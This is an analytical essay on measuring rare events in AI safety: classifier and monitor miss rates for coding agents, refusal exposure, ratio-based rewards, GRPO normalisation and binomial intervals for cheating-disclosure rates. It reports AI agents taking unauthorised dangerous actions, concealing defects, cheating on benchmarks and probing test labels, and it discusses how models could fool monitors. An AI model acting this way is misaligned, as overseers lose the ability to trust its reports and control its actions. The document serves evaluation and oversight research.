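In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier rather than the user decides whether potentially risky actions can go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent did something dangerous that the user had not authorised, and 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data.

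There were only 52 overeager actions, so the 17% represents about nine misses. Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt. In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

Precision depends on how often Claude attempts dangerous actions, which the article does not report. With a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 0.4%, most blocks would be correct only if more than about one action in 200 were dangerous. At one in 10,000, precision would be 2%. Low precision is less of a problem here than in a system where people read every alarm, because Claude usually responds to a block by trying a safer approach. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

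Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with human reviewers. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode in this study, but the results are strong evidence that the testers often approved requests without checking them.

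The article also treats users' 97% approval rate in ordinary use as a sign of careless review. That is much weaker evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The denominators count only flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag the two kinds of session at different rates, so these figures do not show which mode causes more harm per session. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, such harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions.

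In an outside test of attacks hidden in web pages and other content, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the monitor had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

Auto mode had a much higher miss rate in a different test, where it missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes this stress test, which used 128 scenarios based on routine tasks such as cleaning up old code branches. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could cause.

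| Dangerous cases | Number | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | about 9 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% | 4.3% to 7.3% |
| Commands planted in the tester study | 1,053 | 116 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Stress test | 142 | 115 | 81% | 74% to 87% |

Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 17% and 81%, even though the 17% is based on only 52 cases. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions in the stress test, an FPR of 20%. Its TPR was 19%, so it did no better than chance. Its precision was still 55% because 56% of the actions were dangerous. A language model labelled the actions, with some human verification, so labelling errors may have contributed to this result.

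### OpenAI's coding agents and sensitive conversations

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most about one per 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from exercises in which staff tried to provoke misbehaviour. The exercises add real cases, so precision across all the alerts may be higher than in ordinary use.

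No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, meant for misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, so precision at that level is undefined. The lack of flags is good evidence that behaviour the monitor would recognise as scheming is very rare in this setting. Someone involved in the monitoring wrote, in a discussion of the forum post *How we monitor internal coding agents*, that the main problem they see is an obsession with completing the task. Success at catching that behaviour is little evidence of how well the monitor would catch an agent that was hiding its aims.

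OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. The monitor's TPR on such cases could be as low as 48% if there were five reports, but only as low as 93% if there were 50.

Rare conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide are also difficult to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in method can greatly change the reported numbers. If 0.01% of conversations truly belong to one of these categories and a classifier catches them all, reducing its FPR from 0.10% to 0.05% would lower the reported prevalence from 0.11% to 0.06% without any change in the users.

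### Refusal rates weighted by exposure

The frequency of harmful requests also affects what a refusal rate means in deployment. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of binary outcomes, such as pass or fail. The paper proposes multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model does not refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. This gives a joint rate, the estimated share of all queries that are harmful and not refused.

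One illustration combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on one benchmark with prompt frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of prompts involving hate or toxicity. Given how often such prompts occur in WildChat, it would fail to refuse about 1 self-harm prompt and 7 hate or toxicity prompts per 100,000 queries.

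Refusal rates were lower for violence (80.6%) and sexual content (84.8%), and their estimated exposure was far higher. The published results for these two categories match the formula only if their prompt frequencies are swapped. Whether or not they are swapped, the most exposed of the four categories has roughly 800 to 1,000 times the exposure of self-harm, while the shares of prompts not refused differ by a factor of at most nine. Prompt frequencies differ between some categories by a factor of more than 100, so exposure could differ by that much even if refusal rates were identical.

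The calculation assumes that the model refuses real prompts as often as benchmark prompts in the same category. It also gives every unrefused prompt equal weight. A rare failure in the self-harm category may be much more serious than a common one in another category, so the calculation does not show that self-harm deserves less attention.

### Why test and field figures disagree

Test designers often choose cases because they are difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes evaluations of mental health and emotional reliance built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that their error rates do not represent average production traffic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier, but Anthropic says the 7% "should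 not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic".

Other tests use unusually clear cases, which can make a monitor seem better than it would be in use. For the loophole examples in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang and colleagues kept a response only if two experts agreed that it was a deliberate exploit. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes ambiguous behaviour that a deployed monitor would also have to judge.

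Field data have a different bias, because someone must notice a case before it can enter the denominator. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The classifier may miss more of the actions that nobody noticed, which this set excludes. The developers also tuned the classifier's first stage on this set, so its miss rate on new cases could be higher than measured. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem with automated cars, where companies differ in which events they record and the operator usually holds the most complete data.

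Tests can also differ in which part of the system they measure. Auto mode allows some actions, such as edits to files inside the project, without consulting the classifier. In the stress test, the published rates imply that 51 of the 142 dangerous actions never reached the classifier. It missed 70% of the 91 that did. Skipping the classifier therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the stress test's overall miss rate and Anthropic's 17%. Most of the rest probably reflects differences in the cases and labels.

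Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases would avoid the bias towards misbehaviour that someone has already noticed, but it takes a lot of work. In the opening example, the monitor misses 10 bad cases in a million, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged cases to find one.

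## Training experiments: ratios as rewards and as targets for model selection

Developers can also use a ratio as a training reward or as the score for choosing between models. A small denominator then affects the model as well as the report about it, because training pushes the model toward a higher ratio, and changing the denominator can be easier than improving the behaviour.

### The gradient of a ratio

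Gradient-based training repeatedly moves a model's parameters in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Suppose the reward is the share of attempted answers that are correct, R = A/B, where A is the expected number of correct answers and B the expected number of attempts. By the quotient rule, the gradient is

∇R = (∇A − R∇B) / B.

The first term pushes towards more correct answers and the second towards fewer attempts. Both terms, and any noise in their estimates, grow as B shrinks.

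If the model would answer a question correctly with probability q, slightly raising its chance of attempting that question changes R in proportion to (q − R)/B. The reward therefore discourages attempts at any question where the model's chance of success is below its current average. As the model drops those questions, its average rises, so the reward then discourages attempts at more of the remaining questions.

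Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, 30 medium ones and 20 hard ones, and the model's chances of success are 90%, 60% and 10%.

| Questions attempted | Correct | Wrong | Correct share of attempts | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 65 | 35 | 65% | 30 |
| Easy and medium | 63 | 17 | 79% | 46 |
| Easy only | 45 | 5 | 90% | 40 |
| One easy question | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

A model rewarded for the share of its answers that are correct would skip the medium questions, even though it gets most of them right. It would also get no more reward for answering 50 easy questions than for answering one.

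A model can also raise some ratios by increasing the denominator. The newer model in the disclosure example disclosed its cheating in one of the four runs where it cheated. If it cheated in 20 more runs and disclosed it each time, its disclosure rate would rise to 21 of 24, or 88%, though it would still have three undisclosed runs. A reward for disclosure alone could therefore teach a model to cheat more.

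### Experiments with factual precision

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on the share of its attempted answers that were correct and tracked how many it attempted. The closest evidence comes from work on factual precision, the share of claims in a long answer that are correct.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. This raised precision by an average of 10.9 points but cut the level of detail by more than 25%. A precision reward would create pressure for the same trade-off, but imitating examples doesn't test such a reward directly. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward that also covered detail brought precision to 68.1%, 23.1 points above the original model, and raised the level of detail by 23%.

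### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, has a different kind of small denominator. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is positive if training should make that attempt more likely:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

This is a normalisation rather than a conditional rate, because the denominator measures how much the rewards vary, not how many cases are eligible. The denominator can still be close to zero. The next table shows 16 attempts with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

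| Successes | Failure, with division | Success, with division | Failure, without | Success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 15 of 16 | −3.87 | +0.26 | −0.94 | +0.06 |
| 16 of 16 | no failures | 0/0 | no failures | 0 |

When all the rewards are identical, implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, so the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no signal.

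Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe dividing by the standard deviation as a source of difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for very large groups, a prompt with success rate p has an influence on the model proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and p(1 − p) without it.

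An evenly split prompt has the largest total pull on training with or without the division. A prompt with one failure in 16 responses has 48% of that pull with the division and 23% without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the bias by saying that the division makes nearly unanimous groups "louder" than evenly split ones, which is true of the one response that differs from the rest but not of the group as a whole.

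This extra weight may be useful in safety training, because developers want to eliminate the last few failures. But the division can only amplify a failure that occurs in the group. If a model fails on 0.1% of attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no failures, and those groups provide no signal under either method.

Graded scores cause a different problem. Suppose a judge scores 16 equally safe responses, and its scores vary around a mean of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a response that scores 0.01 above the mean an advantage of 1, even though the difference is meaningless. In a group whose responses really differ in safety, with a standard deviation of 0.30, a response that scores 0.30 above the mean gets the same advantage. The model therefore learns as much from the judge's noise as from real differences in safety.

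Dropping the division also makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one attempt in a group succeeds, the advantages shrink nearly threefold for groups of 8 attempts and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. A fair comparison of the two methods may therefore need a different learning rate for each.

Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, so Liu and colleagues' experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by the spread. Dividing by length gives a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one. When they trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even as its reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. This is fairly good evidence that training can exploit a denominator the model controls,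 although here the model benefits from making it larger.

### A conditional rate inside the training signal

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao et al., 2026) adds a true conditional rate to GRPO to teach models when to abstain. The model responds to each question eight times and gets +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The method then calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers that were correct, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention. It skips this step if the model abstained all eight times.

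This design doesn't reward a model for shrinking the denominator, because a high success rate makes abstaining less rewarding. But the rate is very noisy when there are few attempts. With one attempt and seven abstentions, p̂ can only be 0 or 1, so the adjustment is +1 or −1, even if the model's true chance of success is 50% and the adjustment should be zero. GRPO by itself gives the abstentions an advantage of +0.38 or −0.38, which is less than half the size of the adjustment.

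The adjustment improved the abstention F1 score on 17 of 31 datasets. If it had no effect, 17 or more datasets would still improve by chance about 36% of the time. Pan and colleagues also report only one training run per configuration, so there is little evidence that the adjustment helps.

### Training for monitorability

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid conditional rates in their reward. Their method trains a model to write chains of thought that contain more information about its outputs. For each prompt, the model produces n pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for a pair is

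log [ P(o | its own z) / average P(o | each of the n z's) ] / length of o.

The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the others. The denominator is an average over n chains, including the output's own, so it is at least 1/n of the numerator, and the log ratio can't exceed log n. The reward requires no labels for misbehaviour, so every response is eligible.

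The method can still have a small denominator. It standardises the rewards within each group by dividing by their standard deviation, so when all the chains are about equally informative, it can amplify noise as GRPO does.

Anwar and colleagues use conditional rates again when they evaluate the trained models. In one experiment, they started with a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. The next table gives the share of conversations about defective products in which each model denied the defect, and the monitor's recall (TPR) on those denials. The last column multiplies the denial rate by the share of denials that the monitor missed.

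| Model | Denied the defect | Monitor's recall | Denied and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Trained to conceal | 55.6% | 39.5% | 33.6% |
| After monitorability training | 24.5% | 93.1% | 1.7% |
| The same, with no limit on output changes | 0% | undefined | 0% |

By recall alone, the original model looks less monitorable than the one trained to conceal defects. But the published percentages imply that the original model denied a defect in only three of 428 conversations, so the 95% interval for its recall is 0 to 71%. The joint rate in the last column fell from 33.6% to 1.7% because of both fewer denials and better detection, which supports the paper's main conclusion.

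Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also kept the monitorability score out of the reward. They trained some models on a correct reward and others on a faulty one, such as one for exceeding a stated word limit. In training, they subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the spread. Describing the faulty reward in the prompt during training raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 points, depending on the metric.

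One of their metrics is g-mean², which divides by the estimated effect of the faulty reward. This denominator is far from zero, because models trained on the faulty reward exploited it in at least 59% of responses, while control models showed the same behaviour in at most 15%. The score's true-negative rate is less reliable. In five of the nine combinations of model and task, the exploitation rate rounds to 100%, so the true-negative rate for those models depends on very few responses, or none.

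### The share of a gap that a method closes

Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to write shorter chains of thought, which made it less monitorable, and then measured how much of the loss their method recovered:

loss recovered = (score after recovery − compressed score) / (original score − compressed score).

On MMLU-Pro, 100 steps of compression lowered the monitorability score by only 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 4, so a gain of 0.038 counts as a recovery of 79%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 200 steps lowered the score by 0.314, so a gain of 0.177 counts as only 56%, even though it is the larger improvement. The main problem is that the percentage does not show how little there was to recover on MMLU-Pro. Noise matters less here, because MMLU-Pro has thousands of questions and the standard errors of its scores are around 0.002.

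Performance gap recovered (PGR) has the same form. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 to study whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels, as an analogy for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. PGR is

(performance with the method − weak model's performance) / (strong model's performance − weak model's performance),

where the strong model's performance comes from training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means that the method closed the whole gap.

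One extra point of accuracy adds 0.1 to PGR when the gap is 10 percentage points and 0.5 when the gap is 2 points. When the two models perform equally well, PGR is undefined, and if noise puts the strong model slightly below the weak one, better methods get lower scores.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used PGR as the target for nine AI agents doing alignment research (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). On a dataset of chat preferences, two researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly because the performance gap between them was substantial, which kept PGR's denominator away from zero.

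The agents also could not raise PGR by shrinking the denominator. The weak and strong performances were fixed, so ∇B was zero and maximising PGR on one dataset was the same as maximising accuracy. The agents' cheating affected only the numerator. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. A small gap would matter more if a developer averaged PGR over several datasets, because the dataset with the smallest gap could dominate the average.

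*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a similar target. For each safety benchmark, it divided the improvement by the headroom, the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. It used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 and there were at least 25 examples to score.

These limits prevent the worst cases but still allow a lot of noise. With 200 examples and a score of 0.9, the standard error is 2.1 points, or 21% of the headroom. At a score of 0.5, it is 3.5 points, but only 7% of the headroom. The agents maximised the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any result is at or below the untrained model's score. Noise on one benchmark with little headroom could therefore reduce the mean to zero despite real improvement on the others.

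### Choosing a checkpoint by a noisy rate

Developers save checkpoints, or copies of a model at different stages of training, and choose one to keep. If they choose by a conditional rate, they tend to pick a checkpoint with few eligible cases, because rates based on few cases vary most.

Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true disclosure rate of 50%. Each of the ten early checkpoints cheats in 200 test runs, and each of the ten late ones cheats in four. The highest observed rate among the early checkpoints will be about 55%. There is a 98% chance that at least one late checkpoint will show 75% or more. A developer who selects the checkpoint with the highest observed rate will almost certainly choose a late one and believe that it discloses cheating unusually often.

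The choice happens to be good in this example because the late checkpoints cheat far less. If the rate were the share of attempted answers that were correct, the same procedure would favour a checkpoint that answered almost nothing. Developers could also make the opposite mistake by rejecting late checkpoints because of a falling score, as could have happened with OpenAI's sandbagging evaluation.

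No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of checkpoint selection directly, but the automated researchers' results show how selection favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues point out that each agent team's best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore biased upwards. Their monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". For all ten alignment failures, the top-ranked methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents never saw, so luck does not entirely explain the improvements.

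### Joint-rate rewards and minimum counts

A developer can avoid the incentive to shrink the denominator by giving every response a reward and averaging over all of them. A common rule for abstention gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then raises the expected reward only if the chance of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold stays fixed, whereas under a ratio reward it rises with the model's average. The developer has to choose λ, which means deciding how many correct answers offset one wrong one.

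A joint reward can still teach a model to abstain too much. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that loses points on average if it answers everything. Training lowers its general tendency to answer, including on questions it would probably get right. If the model answers with probability p, the training signal for the decision to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), so it fades as the model stops answering. The signal from the usual penalty for departing from the original model fades by the same factor, so it can't pull the model back. Meanwhile the average reward rises from negative values towards zero, which looks like progress.

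Within ten training steps, the rule made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. Che and colleagues prove that this collapse requires several conditions, including that the model's decisions on different prompts depend on shared parameters, so not every joint reward will cause it.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of λ, the penalty for wrong answers. If only one response in a group of G is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) when it is correct and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 82%, but it learns to answer when that chance is above 50%. Che and colleagues propose having the model always give an answer and a confidence level during training, with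 a score that rewards accurate confidence. The developer then sets the confidence threshold for abstaining at deployment.

For the disclosure example, a joint reward could subtract a point for each run with undisclosed cheating. The model could raise its reward by cheating less or disclosing more, but not by adding disclosed cheating. However, the reward would not ensure that the remaining cheating was easy to detect, and it would provide little signal once cheating was rare. If a monitor classified runs as disclosed or undisclosed, the model could also learn to fool the monitor. Anwar and colleagues leave monitor feedback out of their reward partly for this reason.

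Developers who want to keep a ratio can require a minimum number of eligible cases. When they choose between checkpoints, a minimum of 50 cheating runs would exclude the late checkpoints that had only four, but it would also exclude a model that had stopped cheating. When the ratio is part of a reward, the minimum can determine how many cases the model attempts. In the example with 100 questions, a model that must attempt at least 50 will answer only the easy ones, and a model that must attempt at least 80 will answer the medium ones too. The developer would therefore have to know in advance how many questions the model should attempt.

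## Estimators and study designs for few eligible cases

In the disclosure example, the older model disclosed its cheating in 30 of 60 cheating runs and the newer model in 1 of 4. Evaluators can compute better uncertainty intervals for these rates, use data from other models, collect more cheating runs or report a different quantity. Better intervals require no new runs, but only more cheating runs add information about the newer model's own disclosure rate.

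### Binomial intervals

Let k be the number of disclosures among m cheating runs, p̂ the observed rate k/m, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wald interval, which most textbooks teach, is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m).

It takes its standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval contains every rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from θ. Solving for θ gives

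(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(m − k)/m + z²/4)) / (m + z²).

Statisticians often call the Clopper–Pearson interval exact, because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. At its lower limit, k or more disclosures would have a 2.5% chance, and at its upper limit, k or fewer would. If B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of a beta distribution, the limits are

B(0.025; k, m − k + 1) and B(0.975; k + 1, m − k).

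The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½ and adds the observed counts, so its limits are

B(0.025; k + ½, m − k + ½) and B(0.975; k + ½, m − k + ½).

| Interval | Older model, 30 of 60 | Newer model, 1 of 4 | If the count were 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 37% to 63% | −17% to 67% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 38% to 62% | 5% to 70% | 0% to 49% |
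| Clopper–Pearson | 37% to 63% | 1% to 81% | 0% to 60% |
| Jeffreys | 38% to 62% | 3% to 72% | 0% to 44% |

With no disclosures, the Wald interval is the single point 0 for any m. Wilson's upper limit is z²/(m + z²), and Clopper–Pearson's is 1 − 0.025^(1/m). The lower Jeffreys limit is set to zero by convention. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, consider the upper Jeffreys limit too small in this case and suggest using Clopper–Pearson's instead.

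The data do not show that disclosure fell. By every method, the newer model's interval contains the older model's whole interval. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 49 percentage points below the older model's disclosure rate to 22 points above it. If the newer model's true rate were still 50%, there would be a 31% chance of it disclosing in at most one of four runs.

### Why the normal approximation fails

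The Wald interval can fail even in large samples. Brown and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because, with 592 cases, the interval computed from a single event no longer reaches 0.5%, and about 15% of samples have exactly one event.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often intervals contained the true success rate in simulated language-model evaluations. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 evaluations for each combination of rate and sample size, using 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Nominal 95% Wald intervals, which use the normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer.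 Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their nominal coverage. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to theirs at every sample size.

The main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior. When they drew the rates from other distributions, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation. The simulations also average over all rates from 0 to 1, so the 92.5% figure is too optimistic for rates close to zero.

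Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". But Clopper–Pearson is the only one of the four intervals that guarantees at least 95% coverage. If the true rate is about 0.18/m, the Wilson interval covers it only 84% of the time in large samples, because a single success pushes the lower limit above the true rate. For a disclosure rate, this error makes the model look more open than it is, so Clopper–Pearson is safer for claiming that disclosure exceeds some minimum.

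A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model's rate is lower than another's. With the uniform priors that Bowyer and colleagues use, the probability that the newer model's true disclosure rate is below the older model's is about 80%. That probability was 50% before any data, so four cheating runs provide only weak evidence of a fall.

### Partial pooling

If an evaluator has tested many similar models, their disclosure rates provide information about a new one. Partial pooling uses a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), to describe how the true rate varies between models. After k disclosures in m cheating runs, the distribution for that model becomes Beta(α + k, β + m − k), with a mean of

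(α + k) / (α + β + m).

Suppose earlier models suggest a Beta(5, 5) prior, which has a mean of 50% and carries as much weight as ten cheating runs. The newer model's distribution becomes Beta(6, 8), so its estimated disclosure rate rises from 25% to 43%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 68%. The older model's estimate stays at 50%. Pooling has narrowed the newer model's interval by assuming that this model resembles the others.

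The same method can pool prompts instead of models. Feng and colleagues choose α and β to maximise the likelihood of the success counts for all prompts together, which accounts for the noise in each prompt's rate and allows different numbers of attempts per prompt. In a simulation with 159 prompts and true values of α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimates from 50 attempts per prompt were nearly as good as those from 1,000. With these values, an attack that failed in all ten attempts on a prompt would have an estimated success rate of 2.8% per attempt and a 57% chance of at least one success in the next 100. Without pooling, the estimated chance of success would be zero for any number of further attempts.

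Partial pooling can hide a real difference between models. Suppose the newer model's true disclosure rate is 5% and it discloses in none of its four cheating runs. With the Beta(5, 5) prior, the estimate is 36% and the interval is 14% to 61%, which excludes the true rate. On average, the estimate would not fall below 10% until the model had cheated about 80 times. This is a serious problem in safety evaluation, where tests are often meant to find the model that has stopped behaving like its predecessors. Evaluators who pool should therefore publish the raw counts too.

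Two models are also too few to estimate how much disclosure rates vary between models, so the strength of the prior would be mostly the analyst's choice. For example, a prior worth 100 runs would put the newer model's estimate at 49%.

### Testing and smoothing against a reference group

Briscoe and colleagues offer two methods for comparing a small group with a larger reference group. One, the MATCH test, calculates how often a group of the same size would score at or below the observed score if it behaved like the reference group. In their example, a classifier is 80% accurate on a group of 100 and 75% accurate on the reference group. Chance alone would produce a score of 80% or lower about 90% of the time, so the gap could easily be noise.

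For a conditional rate, the test also averages over the number of eligible cases that the reference group's base rate would produce. In the disclosure example, the older model's base rate of 3% implies about 60 cheating runs in 2,000. A disclosure rate of 25% or less would have a probability below 0.1%, so the test would show a clear difference. But the newer model had only four cheating runs, which makes the probability 31%. To test disclosure alone, an evaluator should fix the denominator at its observed value. The test also treats the reference group's rates as known exactly, a limitation that Briscoe and colleagues leave to future work.

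Their second method, cross-prior smoothing, adds a small number of imaginary cases, λ, to the group's table, split among the cells in the reference group's proportions. They tested it on ten groups from two datasets, one of criminal risk assessments and one of incomes. For each group, they drew a million subsamples at every size from 5 to 150 and measured how far each subsample's score was from the whole group's score. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error for all 15 metrics. Values of λ from 5 to 20 worked well, and values of 40 or more tended to do worse than 10.

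When eligible cases are rare, smoothing the whole table hardly affects a conditional rate. In the older model's runs, 1.5% contain disclosed cheating and 1.5% contain undisclosed cheating. Smoothing with λ = 10 adds ten imaginary runs to the newer model's table in the older model's proportions, so each kind of cheating gains only 0.15 runs and the disclosure rate becomes 1.15/4.3, or 27%. Adding all ten to the cheating runs would give 43%, as in the partial pooling example.

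| Method | Newer model, 1 of 4 | If it had never cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 25% | undefined |
| Partial pooling with Beta(5, 5) | 43% | 50% |
| Smoothing the whole table, λ = 10 | 27% | 50% |

The last column shows a risk of both methods. If a model has no cheating runs, its estimate is the average of other models or the rate of the reference group, and readers who see only the 50% cannot tell that the model had none.

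Smoothing does better in these experiments the more the groups resemble each other. Even in the group that Briscoe and colleagues chose as a hard case, each cell's share of the table was within 11 percentage points of its share in the reference group. A new model may differ from an old one by much more, especially if training has targeted the behaviour being measured.

### Sampling until there are enough cheating runs

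Under inverse sampling, an evaluator keeps testing until the model has produced a set number of eligible cases, m, instead of fixing the number of runs. Reaching 60 cheating runs would take about 30,000 runs of the newer model on average, and the newer model's disclosure rate would then have the same denominator as the older model's. The usual binomial intervals apply because m is fixed.

The decision to stop must depend only on the number of cheating runs. An evaluator who watches the disclosures and stops when the disclosure rate looks high will overestimate that rate. If the r-th cheating run occurs on run N, r/N slightly overestimates the base rate of cheating on average, and (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate.

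Inverse sampling needs a limit on the number of runs, because a model that never cheats would keep the test going forever. If the limit is 30,000 runs and no cheating occurs, the disclosure rate is still undefined, but the rule of three puts the base rate of cheating, and therefore the rate of undisclosed cheating, below 0.01%.

An evaluator who has to fix the number of runs in advance can divide the number of eligible cases needed, m, by the base rate. This gives the average number of runs required, but a test of that size has roughly a 50% chance of producing too few eligible cases. The next table therefore also gives the number of runs with a 95% chance of producing enough. It assumes a base rate of 0.2% and uses the Wilson interval for an observed rate of 50%, whose margin is 0.98/√(m + 3.84).

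| Cheating runs needed | Margin of error | Average number of runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 points | 5,000 | 7,900 |
| 30 | 17 points | 15,000 | 19,800 |
| 100 | 10 points | 50,000 | 58,500 |
| 385 | 5 points | 192,500 | 209,000 |

The evaluator would need about 55 cheating runs from the newer model, to compare with the older model's 60, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in disclosure from 50% to 25%. Getting 55 cheating runs takes about 27,500 total runs on average, and about 34,000 for a 95% chance of getting that many.

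These plans depend on a base rate that may be uncertain. Four cheating runs in 2,000 are consistent with a base rate from 0.05% to 0.5%, so getting 100 cheating runs could take between 20,000 and 180,000 runs. Inverse sampling avoids this problem because it adapts to the true rate.

### Oversampling tasks that tempt the model

Evaluators can get more cheating runs from the same budget by choosing tasks where cheating is likely. Suppose a tenth of tasks contain an obvious loophole and account for 90% of the newer model's cheating. The model then cheats in 1.8% of runs on these tasks and 0.02% of runs on the others. If the evaluator uses loophole tasks for 1,800 of the 2,000 runs, the model will cheat about 32 times instead of four.

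To estimate the disclosure rate for the original mix of tasks, the evaluator has to weight each cheating run by how common its task type is in that mix, divided by how common it is in the test. Cheating runs on loophole tasks get a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and those on other tasks get 0.9/0.1, or 9. The weighted disclosure rate is the total weight of the disclosed cheating runs divided by the total weight of all cheating runs.

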